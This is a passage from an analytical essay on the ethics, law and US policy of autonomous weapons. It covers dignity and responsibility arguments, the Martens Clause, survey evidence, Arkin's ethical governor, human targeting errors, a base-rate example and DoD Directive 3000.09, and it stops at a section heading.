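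Lim objects that calling death by machine undignified simply because a machine caused it assumes the conclusion. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Lim quotes, asks why an instant death from a robot's bullet is worse than being burned, bludgeoned or hit by a cruise missile. One answer is that soldiers have feelings about killing and machines do not. Lim replies that soldiers in battle rarely have the time or calm to feel the gravity of killing, so this answer would condemn much human fighting as well. Feelings also get people killed, as when an American helicopter gunner in Iraq in 2007 mistook a journalist's camera for a gun. We also cannot rule out that machines will one day have emotions, which might work differently from ours, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

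The point about soldiers in battle is the strongest objection to this view. Defenders can answer that no rule could guarantee that an operator thinks about the target, and that they ask only for someone in a position to do so. But this weaker requirement is not met when the operator has no time to think.

### Missiles and mines

Armies already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A missile officer may never learn who was in the building, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If missiles and mines are compatible with human dignity, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon is not.

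Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, supports a ban but takes seriously an objection to one argument for it. The argument starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which held that even in war, what we do to people must be aimed at them as people. When a robot decides to attack, Sparrow says, this relationship between killer and target is missing, and in a sense nobody decides that the target should die. But he acknowledges that this reasoning treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, whose relation to the victims is much the same as that of someone who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometers away.

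The ICRC distinguishes missiles from autonomous weapons on the grounds that a person picked the missile's specific target. It accepts the comparison with mines, and says that people who lay them could be seen as delegating the decision to kill in a primitive way. Consistency then seems to require condemning mines for the same reason. Most states have banned antipersonnel mines, but campaigners won that ban mainly by pointing to dead and maimed civilians, so the ban does little to show that killing without deliberation is wrong in itself.

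Sparrow falls back on what using a weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it shows. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. He admits that this makes the case against the weapons "(much) weaker" than their critics might like, but thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty. The argument also depends on what people feel, which could change once they are used to such weapons.

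### A broken understanding between soldiers

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, answers the missile objection differently. It starts from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other without wronging each other, whichever side is in the right, so long as they keep to the rules. Killing normally violates a right, so soldiers must somehow have given that right up. On the paper's account, people who enlist give up the right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers and gain permission to target them in return. This exchange is a model of what the role involves, not an agreement anyone signs, and it rests on a duty to support decent institutions abroad as well as at home, much as a tourist should obey the local police.

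A soldier can make this bargain only with a being that has duties of its own, understands why lives matter and can choose not to use its permission to kill. Skerker and colleagues argue that we can no more give this permission to a machine than to a child, a dog or a power tool. A machine has no fear of death and no projects it cares about, so it cannot appreciate what these things mean to the person it targets. The officer who launches it cannot transfer his own permission to it, just as an accountant may not pass a client's papers to another firm. In the researchers' view, even a machine that perfectly imitated a person, making the same calculation about civilian deaths and launching the same attack, would not be performing the same action.

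A missile officer, by contrast, chooses the target himself and is the kind of being to whom the enemy gave permission, however far away he sits. The account therefore separates missiles from sophisticated autonomous weapons, but it handles simple autonomous weapons less well. Skerker and colleagues concede that a weapon too crude to follow the rules of war is a mere means, and that the person who uses it does the killing. Their objection therefore applies to a machine that picks its targets as carefully as a good soldier, but not to a drone that dives at anything warm. The human-likeness standard ranks the careful machine above the drone.

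The comparison with the accountant is also open to the reply that a client can agree to let the accountant use another firm, and soldiers could likewise agree to let enemy officers use machines. They might have good reason to if machines recognized surrender more reliably than frightened men do. Skerker and colleagues would answer that once a sophisticated machine picks the target, the officer is no longer targeting anybody. That answer brings back Sparrow's question of whether the machine is a killer or a tool, which the idea of a bargain was meant to avoid.

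They aim to explain an aversion that many people feel, and they do not claim that their objection outweighs every benefit. One of the three admits to finding death by robot no more horrible than death by terrorist.

### When dignity might require the machine

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, agrees that dignity matters but argues that it sometimes favors the weapons. Kahn's basic test for respecting dignity is that an attack in a just war must be militarily necessary, distinguish soldiers from civilians, not target civilians, and minimize incidental harm to them. A machine passes if its behavior is "functionally isomorphic" with a responsible combatant's, meaning that it follows the same pattern. This test is close to the least demanding version of the human-likeness standard.

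Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a vital position. The only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians, while an advanced machine would very probably not. Kahn concludes that dignity permits the officer to use the machine, and requires it if taking the position would also prevent mass atrocities. In another version, a disciplined company of soldiers is also available, but the machine is even less likely to hit civilians. Kahn argues that dignity still requires using the machine unless something else counts against it.

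Killing enemy soldiers by machine might still express contempt for them. Kahn is willing to grant this but counts it as a lesser violation of dignity. Basic dignity concerns a person's ability to direct their own life. Torture and enslavement attack that ability, and Kahn thinks an army also disregards it when it passes up a chance to protect civilians. For Kahn, avoiding basic violations always takes priority over avoiding lesser ones. Kahn admits that this distinction needs more work, and the argument depends heavily on it.

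The officer could also send the same machine forward with a person approving its targets, an option Kahn leaves out. This might protect the civilians equally well without the contempt. Kahn's dilemma arises only when the enemy is jamming the link or there is no time for approval, but such cases are no longer unusual. If machines become as reliable as Kahn supposes, defenders of a rule that a person must always decide have to accept that it will sometimes lead to more civilian deaths.

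### Who answers for the death

The best-known argument about blame comes from Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots", and Skerker and colleagues set it out premise by premise. Sparrow imagines weapons that function almost like human agents but are not full moral agents. He holds that nobody may wage war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy soldiers they kill, whether the killings are lawful or criminal. He therefore considers it wrong to use such a weapon if nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes.

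Suppose a weapon of this kind, working as designed, kills the goatherd. Neither its programmer nor the commander, who ordered a lawful search for fighters, chose him. Heyns notes that the programmer may have been unable to foresee what the weapon would do, and the ICRC reports doubts about whether courts could convict a commander who did not know how it would behave. The machine selected him, but it cannot understand blame, and punishing it would be pointless.

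The responsibility gap is narrower than it looks. An officer who sends an unpredictable weapon to a hillside where shepherds work is reckless, like someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park. We can blame the officer for the launch even though he did not choose the victim. We can also blame a programmer who hid a known fault. The gap remains when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon that makes a freak mistake. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, as Lim reports, reply that we accept such gaps with other technologies when the risk is low enough. Purves and Jenkins had earlier objected that if a machine never made mistakes, it would be hard to see why it mattered that nobody would be to blame for one.

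Sparrow himself later conceded that the argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy. He thought that at least some of the weapons military laboratories were planning in 2016 would probably have no agency and would arguably just carry out the intentions of whoever launched them.

A machine that made only the mistakes soldiers make would narrow the responsibility gap further, because its commander could foresee them. But when an exhausted soldier shoots a civilian, we can blame both the soldier and the officer who sent him on patrol, and we could not blame the machine in the same way.

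### Building a machine that could take the blame

Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, sees no obstacle in principle to building a machine that bears the soldier's share of responsibility. The fact that a program determines what the machine does need not rule this out. Zárdai borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which scientists have secretly put a chip in a killer's brain that will make him shoot if he hesitates. He never hesitates, so the chip does nothing. He is responsible for shooting even though he could not have done otherwise.

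A responsible machine, however, would have to hold values and reflect on them, recognize facts as moral reasons, feel for others, know that it had something to lose, and be able to give and receive praise and blame. Zárdai assumes that anything with all these capacities would also be conscious, so it would be wrong to manufacture it for war. Its makers would be sending a creature that can suffer and feel fear into battle, having given it no other purpose in life. Human soldiers at least have families to support or plans for afterwards. Such machines might also bring back weaknesses that armies hoped to remove, including boredom, anger, corruption and the urge to desert.

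Zárdai therefore argues that nobody should let a machine kill unsupervised if it is not like us in these ways, because it cannot be responsible. This includes a machine that behaves as a human would without being like us in these ways. If a machine is like us in these ways, Zárdai argues that nobody should build it to fight.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. It assumes that any responsible machine would be conscious, and it applies to machines made solely for war. A conscious machine that had other choices and volunteered would be harder to rule out on these grounds. Even if it were wrong to make a machine for war, that machine could decide as responsibly as any soldier. Zárdai gives a reason not to build the only kind of machine that could satisfy the "unless" clause on its strictest reading, but does not show that the clause is false.

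### The Martens Clause and public opinion

Campaigners want the law to reflect these objections, and they rely on the Martens Clause. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, large and small powers could not agree on how much authority an occupying army should have over the local population. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed as a compromise that, where the treaty did not cover a case, people would remain protected by international law as it arises from custom, the laws of humanity and the demands of public conscience. The clause now appears in Additional Protocol I and many weapons treaties.

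Human Rights Watch describes three readings of the Martens Clause's legal force. Some lawyers think the clause only reminds states that customary law still applies where treaties are silent. Others treat humanity and public conscience as independent legal standards, so that a weapon that violates either is unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view, that the two should guide the interpretation of doubtful rules. Human Rights Watch thinks the clause at least obliges states to consider both. It argues that autonomous weapons fail both tests, because machines lack compassion and the natural human reluctance to kill, and because the public objects to them.

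The main precedent for this view is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before armies had used the weapons widely. Delegates and campaigners had called them inhumane and abhorrent to the conscience of humanity. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can picture permanent blindness, while a bullet from an autonomous weapon does the same damage as any other.

The evidence about public conscience is mixed. In a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 percent opposed the trend toward using fully autonomous weapons, as did 73 percent of active-duty military respondents. Human Rights Watch concedes that the wording of questions can sway polls, and gives more weight to experts who have thought about the subject at length. Giving experts more weight is reasonable, but it makes it easy to discount a poll with an unwelcome result.

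A more recent survey gives campaigners less support than they might hope for. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report an online survey by the polling company Ipsos of 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images, and three were lethal. Each group ranged from advice to full autonomy. The fully autonomous lethal use was a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

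That item was the least popular in all nine countries. Support fell as the machine took over more of the decision, and among the lethal uses it fell most sharply when the human no longer had any part in it. But the United Kingdom was the only country where the fully autonomous system's average rating, 3.89, was below 4, the middle of the scale. Average ratings elsewhere were lukewarm or mildly favorable.

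Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents whether they objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. The answer had almost no bearing on support across all six uses together, but stronger objections went with lower support for the autonomous lethal system (standardized coefficient −0.17). The coefficient for seeing AI as good for society in general was 0.74, more than four times as large.

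The survey may understate opposition. It asked about a defensive system that attacks "enemy units", and the researchers suspect, probably rightly, that a question about a drone hunting individual people would have drawn more hostile answers. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons. Still, Sparrow's argument depends on people feeling that killing by robot treats the victim like vermin, and an average near the middle of the scale is weak evidence that they do.

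## The view that only results matter

Kahn's officer sends the machine forward because it will probably spare the civilians, but Kahn still counts contempt for the enemy against that choice. The outcome standard ignores contempt and judges a weapon only by what happens when armies use it, such as how many civilians it harms and how many lawful targets it hits, however it makes its decisions.

The view is most persuasive from the perspective of people who might be hit. Suppose an army is searching a district for fighters and can send either exhausted infantry or a machine that makes a fifth as many mistakes. A family living there would presumably want the machine. It would be strange to tell them that they must face the infantry because the soldiers might think about them first. We often judge medical treatments by their results too. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why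 it helped, because trials showed that it did.

A person can hold this view without believing that such a machine exists yet. The view also doesn't give armies a general license, since anyone who holds it would condemn both a careless machine and a careless platoon.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, is convinced that machines can behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. A robot feels no anger or panic, can carry radar that works through walls, and can combine reports from many sources faster than a person. A robot in a unit of human soldiers could also report what they do, which might restrain them. His best reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. A soldier who hears the goatherd's shot may feel that it is too dangerous to keep looking, but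 a drone can watch until the wolf appears because the army risks losing only the drone.

His laboratory at Georgia Tech built a prototype of software to keep such a machine within the law. The engineers called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out, and it handles each proposal in steps:

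1. It turns sensor data and intelligence into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It treats a target as identified only if the system's confidence exceeds a threshold fixed before the mission.
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and stay in permanent memory, where changing them takes special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for that mission. One violation blocks the attack.
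3. It checks whether any rule of engagement requires an attack. If none does, the weapon holds fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. It then looks up the remaining harm in a table that grades targets from 1 to 5 by military importance. A grade 1 target justifies no collateral damage, and a grade 5 target justifies a high level of it.
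5. If the proposal fails at any step, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

The group tried this on a simulated drone. In one mission the drone found enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another it found a convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi, under a rule that required attacks on convoys. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and chose one for a 500-pound bomb that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi.

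No soldier deliberates like this, but that does not matter on the outcome standard. The third step partly answers the fear that machines would kill everyone the law allows them to kill, because the governor allows firing only when there is a reason to fire and no reason not to. But the hardest legal judgment, how much civilian harm is too much, depends on the values in the table, which the researchers invented for the demonstration. Whoever fills in the real table decides about the taxi before it has parked there, which is what Lieblich objects to.

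The governor also depends entirely on its first step, telling fighters from civilians. Its designers assumed that machines would eventually do this accurately, and Arkin lists it among the "daunting problems" that remain. If the sensors misidentify the goatherd as a fighter with high confidence, none of the rules will protect him.

### The survey of soldiers in Iraq

Arkin's case depends on a comparison with soldiers, so he needs evidence about how they behave. He relies mainly on a survey that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006, the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. In Arkin's list of its findings, about 10 percent of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Fewer than half thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect (47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of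 Marines), and 17 percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, the Army doctors Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) report on 1,320 soldiers. Of these, 173 (13 percent) said they had damaged property unnecessarily, 77 (6 percent) had hit or kicked a noncombatant without need, and 490 (37 percent) had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces. The two accounts do not quite match. Property damage alone exceeds the 10 percent headline figure, though the headline figure includes Marines. Arkin's list implies that 55 percent of soldiers would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, while Warner and colleagues put the figure at 44 percent, which would help Arkin's argument.

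The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, took the more comfortable view that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That might be true of torture, but it cannot be true of mistreatment in general, since one in ten had admitted to it.

The survey is good evidence that some soldiers treat civilians badly, but much weaker evidence for autonomous weapons, because its questions were about kicks, insults, broken property and attitudes. A weapon that selects its own targets replaces a soldier in deciding whom to shoot. The survey gives no figure for how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which is the error rate a machine would have to beat.

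Soldiers can also improve. After a second survey in 2007 gave similar results, commanders in one part of Iraq had unit leaders hold discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before this training with 421 from the same brigade about three months after it. Reports of unnecessary property damage fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and willingness to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant rose from 41.6 to 64.4 percent. Reports of hitting and kicking also fell, from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, but that could be chance. The study did not assign soldiers to the training at random, and some may simply have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, the researchers found that behavior elsewhere in Iraq tended to get worse over time, so experience alone probably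 doesn't explain the improvement.

Arkin treats soldiers' failure to fire as a human failing, but other writers would consider it a virtue. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 percent had the chance. Leveringhaus values the freedom behind such restraint. If only results matter, that freedom has no value in itself, and to judge the soldiers' restraint we would have to know what happened because they held their fire.

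### Heller's imperfect human

Heller has better evidence about the moment of decision. He objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with a person who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and acts as intended. Psychologists have spent decades showing that people are not like this, least of all in combat.

Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a soldier comes across children playing with toy guns near their frightened mother. A human would recognize the fear and the game, the campaigners say, and a machine might not. Heller accepts that human understanding can matter here. He then makes the example more realistic. The soldier is now a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and has recently seen a close friend killed, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys. This soldier has the same capacity to understand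 the scene, but he may well not use it.

Heller's survey of the research is long, and three of the findings bear directly on targeting:

- Experimenters showed operators of the Patriot air defense system aircraft whose movements gave conflicting signs of being friendly or hostile. The same information led to different verdicts depending on its order. Misleading signs did more damage when they came early, because operators held on to their first impression.
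- Police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. When the experimenters made them anxious, their rate of wrong responses almost doubled, to nearly 20 percent.
- Naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. They ignored base rates, meaning how common each kind of aircraft was to begin with, and the experienced officers were as biased as the trainees.

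Heller sees the last of these mistakes in the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed dozens of people. The military took the building's arches as a sign that it was a Taliban base, because a known base nearby had similar ones. But arches are common in the region, so they were not evidence that the building was a base.

None of this refutes the sensible version of the human-likeness standard, under which a machine should decide as a competent operator with time to think would. A standard can be good even if people fall short of it. Heller's argument does work against anyone who opposes the weapons on the grounds that a soldier would have noticed the wolf, since many soldiers would not have.

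Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers do. The psychology does not establish this forecast, because showing that people do a job badly does not show that a machine does it better. He also argues that training hardly reduces these biases. That may be right even though the film discussions seem to have worked, because a commander can persuade a soldier to stop smashing furniture without changing what the soldier sees when a man reaches into his coat.

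### Testing the weapon and leaving it alone

Heller and Sharkey both believe that people under time pressure think fast and badly. Sharkey concludes that operators need more time. Heller replies that this time exists only before the battle, so human judgment belongs there. The people who program and launch a weapon can deliberate, consult and rest, while a supervisor watching it attack is under nearly the same strain as a soldier and may also defer to the machine.

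This idea comes from Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". She begins with two accidents. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999, an American guided bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates.

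In Belgrade the bomb went where people had sent it, so no test of the bomb would have prevented the deaths. Cummings therefore wants two layers of certification. Senior people must certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Objective and rigorous tests must also show that the weapon identifies targets, responds to sudden changes and respects the rules of engagement better than humans would in similar circumstances. The weapon also needs protection against hacking. The burden of proof would fall on manufacturers and the armed forces that buy from them, and Cummings would end the American practice of shielding manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

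She thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this test for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges, where it does better than a pilot who is tired and under fire. Weapons that look for moving targets fell far short of it in 2019. She showed a trained image-recognition system failing to identify a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in unusual positions that are common on a battlefield. Image recognition has improved greatly since, so that example is weak evidence of what a current system could do, but the principle she drew from it does not depend on the date. She argued that if machines ever proved better than people at attacking moving targets, armies would have an obligation to use them.

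### What requiring resemblance would cost

That obligation contradicts the human-likeness standard. In the earlier example, human operators wrongly fire in ten of every thousand encounters with civilians, while the unsupervised machine wrongly fires in two, for reasons no person would share. Cummings's principle requires an army to send the machine, and the human-likeness standard forbids it. If the army follows the standard and sends people, eight more civilians are shot per thousand encounters, and civilians get nothing in return that they would be likely to value. A supervisor would remove the conflict, as with Kahn's officer, but not under jamming or at high speed, when armies most want autonomy.

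Defenders of the standard who accept the extra deaths for the sake of dignity or discretion face Kahn's objection. Others value resemblance to a human operator only as evidence of how a machine will behave. Their answer is more plausible, but it concedes most of the case for the outcome standard, because good enough direct evidence about results would make resemblance unnecessary. The disagreement is then about how much we can learn from the tests.

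Test results may not tell us very much. To be 95 percent confident that a machine wrongly fires in fewer than 1 percent of encounters, testers need about 300 encounters without a single wrong shot. They could run that many on a test range, but it would be hard to make them resemble the war. Cummings herself wrote that engineers could not predict how trained systems would perform in unforeseen conditions, and war consists largely of such conditions. We also don't know the human error rate that the machine would have to beat. The laboratory studies that Heller cites measure particular mistakes in particular simulations, so a fair test would have to put human operators through the same trials as the machine.

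Tests also leave out the enemy, who will try to make the weapon fail in ways its designers did not think of and may have months to study it after certification. Cummings noted that researchers had already fooled systems that read street signs and recognize faces, and she expected similar weaknesses in weapons. Fighters could exploit the governor's rules more simply. Once they learned that the weapon never attacks near a cemetery, they would meet in cemeteries. Human soldiers who respect cemeteries have the same problem, but their commanders can notice the pattern and change their orders within a day.

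This is a reason to certify weapons narrowly, for one kind of target in one kind of place, and to withdraw the certificate when conditions change. By itself it doesn't favor machines that resemble people, because an enemy can study those too, and armies have centuries of practice in deceiving humans.

Anyone who judges autonomous weapons by results should also count the wars they make more likely. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to these weapons is that they would make it easier for democracies to start wars, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. He adds that sparing civilians would make starting a war politically easier still. Cummings concedes that accurate weapons might make governments less inclined toward diplomacy. A machine that halved civilian deaths in each war would save nobody if it led to twice as many similar wars. Heller correctly points out that most weapons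 of the past century have also made wars easier to start, but this is a weak defense of autonomous weapons.

### A thousand people, twenty of them fighters

Even a fair and thorough test can mislead if its result is a single accuracy figure. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and a classifier, meaning software that sorts people into fighters and civilians, examines everyone. It correctly identifies 95 percent of the fighters and 95 percent of the civilians.

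| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as fighters** | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| **Not flagged** | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The classifier finds 19 of the 20 fighters, but it also flags 49 of the 980 civilians (5 percent). Only 19 of the 68 people it flags, or 28 percent, are lawful targets. A weapon that fired at everyone it flagged would kill more than two civilians for each fighter, even though its manufacturer could truthfully describe it as 95 percent accurate.

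The chance that a flagged person is a fighter depends on how many of the people present are fighters as well as on the classifier's accuracy, so "95 percent accurate" does not mean that a flagged person is 95 percent likely to be a fighter. On a front line where half the people are fighters, the same classifier would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, and 95 percent of those flagged would be lawful targets. If all but five of the fighters left the town, only about 9 percent of those flagged there would be. The software would be just as accurate as before, so certifying it on the front line would not show that the people it flags in the town are likely to be fighters.

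Even a useless machine can have high overall accuracy. A machine that flagged nobody would classify 980 of the 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 98 percent. The figure that matters most for civilians is how often the machine flags them by mistake. For 95 percent of those flagged in the town to be fighters, it could flag only one civilian out of 980. That error rate of about 0.1 percent is roughly one-fiftieth that of the machine with the high headline accuracy.

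A human sentry who judges fighters and civilians correctly 95 percent of the time would also pick out 19 fighters and 49 civilians, and the case of Heller's naval officers suggests that the sentry would not realize most of them were civilians. Heller borrows a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation in which a commander has credible intelligence that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof. He finds such a Jeep and destroys it, killing civilians, because he never asked how many cars in the area matched that description, and most of them did.

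The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and a 28 percent chance of being a fighter leaves a great deal of doubt. A flag in the town can therefore justify a second check but not an attack. If the second check is also right 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it will clear all but two or three of the 49 civilians and keep about 18 of the 19 fighters. The share of flagged people who are lawful targets will then rise from 28 percent to about 88 percent. If the second check uses the same camera and looks for the same signs, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and most of that improvement will disappear.

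## What United States policy and suppliers' contracts require

The same classifier worked well on the front line and badly in the town, so much depended on the person who decided where to send it. Some people think human judgment belongs in that decision, and United States policy comes close to their position. They hold that a commander who understands a weapon, knows what else is in the area, and limits where and how long it may search has already exercised judgment over the attack, so nobody needs to attend to each shot.

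The position has several advantages. Armies already work this way with missiles that nobody can call back. It fits Heller's point that people think best before the battle, and commanders can still follow it when the enemy jams the radio link. It also lets supervision vary. A navy could let a weapon operate unsupervised over open sea but require an operator to approve every target near a port. A single rule would be too strict over open sea or too lax near the port.

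The weakness of this position is that the commander, like the officer who launches a Harpy, never considers the particular target. He can also judge well only if the weapon does what he expects, so the position relies heavily on the people who tested the weapon and told him how it behaves.

This position is looser than the human-likeness standard because it permits an unsupervised machine that decides nothing like a person, provided somebody chose sensibly when to use it. It is also stricter, because even a machine that decides exactly like a good operator needs a commander to judge where to send it, as a good soldier does.

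### How the Pentagon sorts weapons

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 policy of the same name. It classifies weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example | Must senior officials review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Semi-autonomous** | An operator | A fire-and-forget missile | No |
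| **Operator-supervised autonomous** | The weapon, while an operator can step in | The Phalanx | Not if it defends a base, vehicle or vessel by attacking equipment rather than people |
| **Other autonomous** | The weapon, with nobody able to step in | The Harpy | Yes, with a narrow exception for non-lethal force against equipment |

These correspond roughly to a human in, on and out of the loop. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That wording allows some damage, which suits the Phalanx, because its crew may be unable to stop a first wrong shot, only a second.

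A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous only if its users follow tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets an operator chose. The same missile could therefore qualify when a crew fires it at a lone ship but not when they fire it into a crowded harbor.

An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as one.

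The line is not always so clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If it may, software decides which tanks in the area belonged to the original formation, which is very close to selecting targets.

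How an army intends to use a weapon also affects its category. Anduril, an American defense company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and they can carry out a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target. So a weapon can count as semi-autonomous because of how its users operate it, even if its software can do more. Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but that restriction is an order rather than a technical limit.

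The directive does not apply to mines at all, although a mine fits its definition of an autonomous weapon better than almost anything else.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of every weapon that the directive covers must let its users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon meets this requirement if its design makes that judgment possible. Separate rules require the people who use it to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. A commander can exercise the judgment instead of the operator, and because it concerns the use of force in general, it may be a single decision to launch that leads to many engagements.

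The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. Some flexibility is reasonable, since the crew of a ship under missile attack should not have to follow the same procedure as an officer planning a raid on a village. But a requirement that can mean something different each time is hard to violate, and the text gives outsiders no standard for deciding whether an officer used too little judgment.

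The rule concerns the relationship between a weapon and the people who use it. How the weapon decides matters only indirectly, because commanders can hardly exercise judgment over a weapon whose behavior they cannot anticipate. A weapon that decided nothing like a human operator does would comply if its users understood when to use it.

### The belief that policy requires a human in the loop

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people think it does, including some who should know. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones for the Pentagon, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes the remark and calls him "simply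 wrong."

Neither the 2012 directive nor the 2023 one requires a "human in the loop", and the 2023 directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that would break such a rule. Just Security reads the 2023 directive as not currently authorizing fully autonomous offensive weapons, and says it knows of no reports that the United States has used any. It seems more accurate to say that such weapons need permission, since the text does not rule out granting it.

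In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement may well describe current practice with AI, but that practice can change without anyone breaking a rule.

### Testing and the duty to stop or ask

People may exercise their judgment long before a weapon fires, so the quality of that judgment depends on how well they know what the weapon will do. The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their tactics to defeat the weapon. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI on new data. Software changes made after the first operational tests need further testing to make sure they have not weakened important safety features.

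The tests check whether the weapon does what its users intend. Failures matter chiefly because they can lead to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, including more civilian harm than the law or their orders allow. Testers must reduce this risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but need not eliminate it. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

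Cummings would require proof that a weapon does better than people in similar circumstances. The American rules don't require this comparison, so a weapon could pass even if soldiers made fewer mistakes, or fail despite being more accurate than soldiers if it still made too many errors for the mission. Because testers judge results, this part of the policy is close to the outcome standard, except that the commander's intentions define a good result.

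Another rule does apply while the weapon is operating. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match its users' intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If jamming also prevents it from contacting an operator, it must end the engagement.

This only slightly resembles the capacity for doubt that some defenders of the human-likeness standard look for in a machine. A drone needs only a clock and a satellite navigation receiver to detect that its time has run out or that it has left its area. Detecting that it may be wrong about a target is harder. Suppose a drone has permission to search the goatherd's hillside until noon, and at eleven it identifies him as a fighter with high confidence. The drone is within all its limits, so the rule does not make it stop. Designers could add a minimum confidence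 level, and good ones probably would, but this would not help when the software is confident and wrong.

The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles to any AI in a weapon. One principle requires the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. Read strictly, this would rule out a weapon like the Harpy if AI guided it, because no one can switch the Harpy off in flight. The Pentagon can hardly have intended this, because the directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes ones without a supervisor, and the directive explains how to get them approved.

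### Senior review and the waiver

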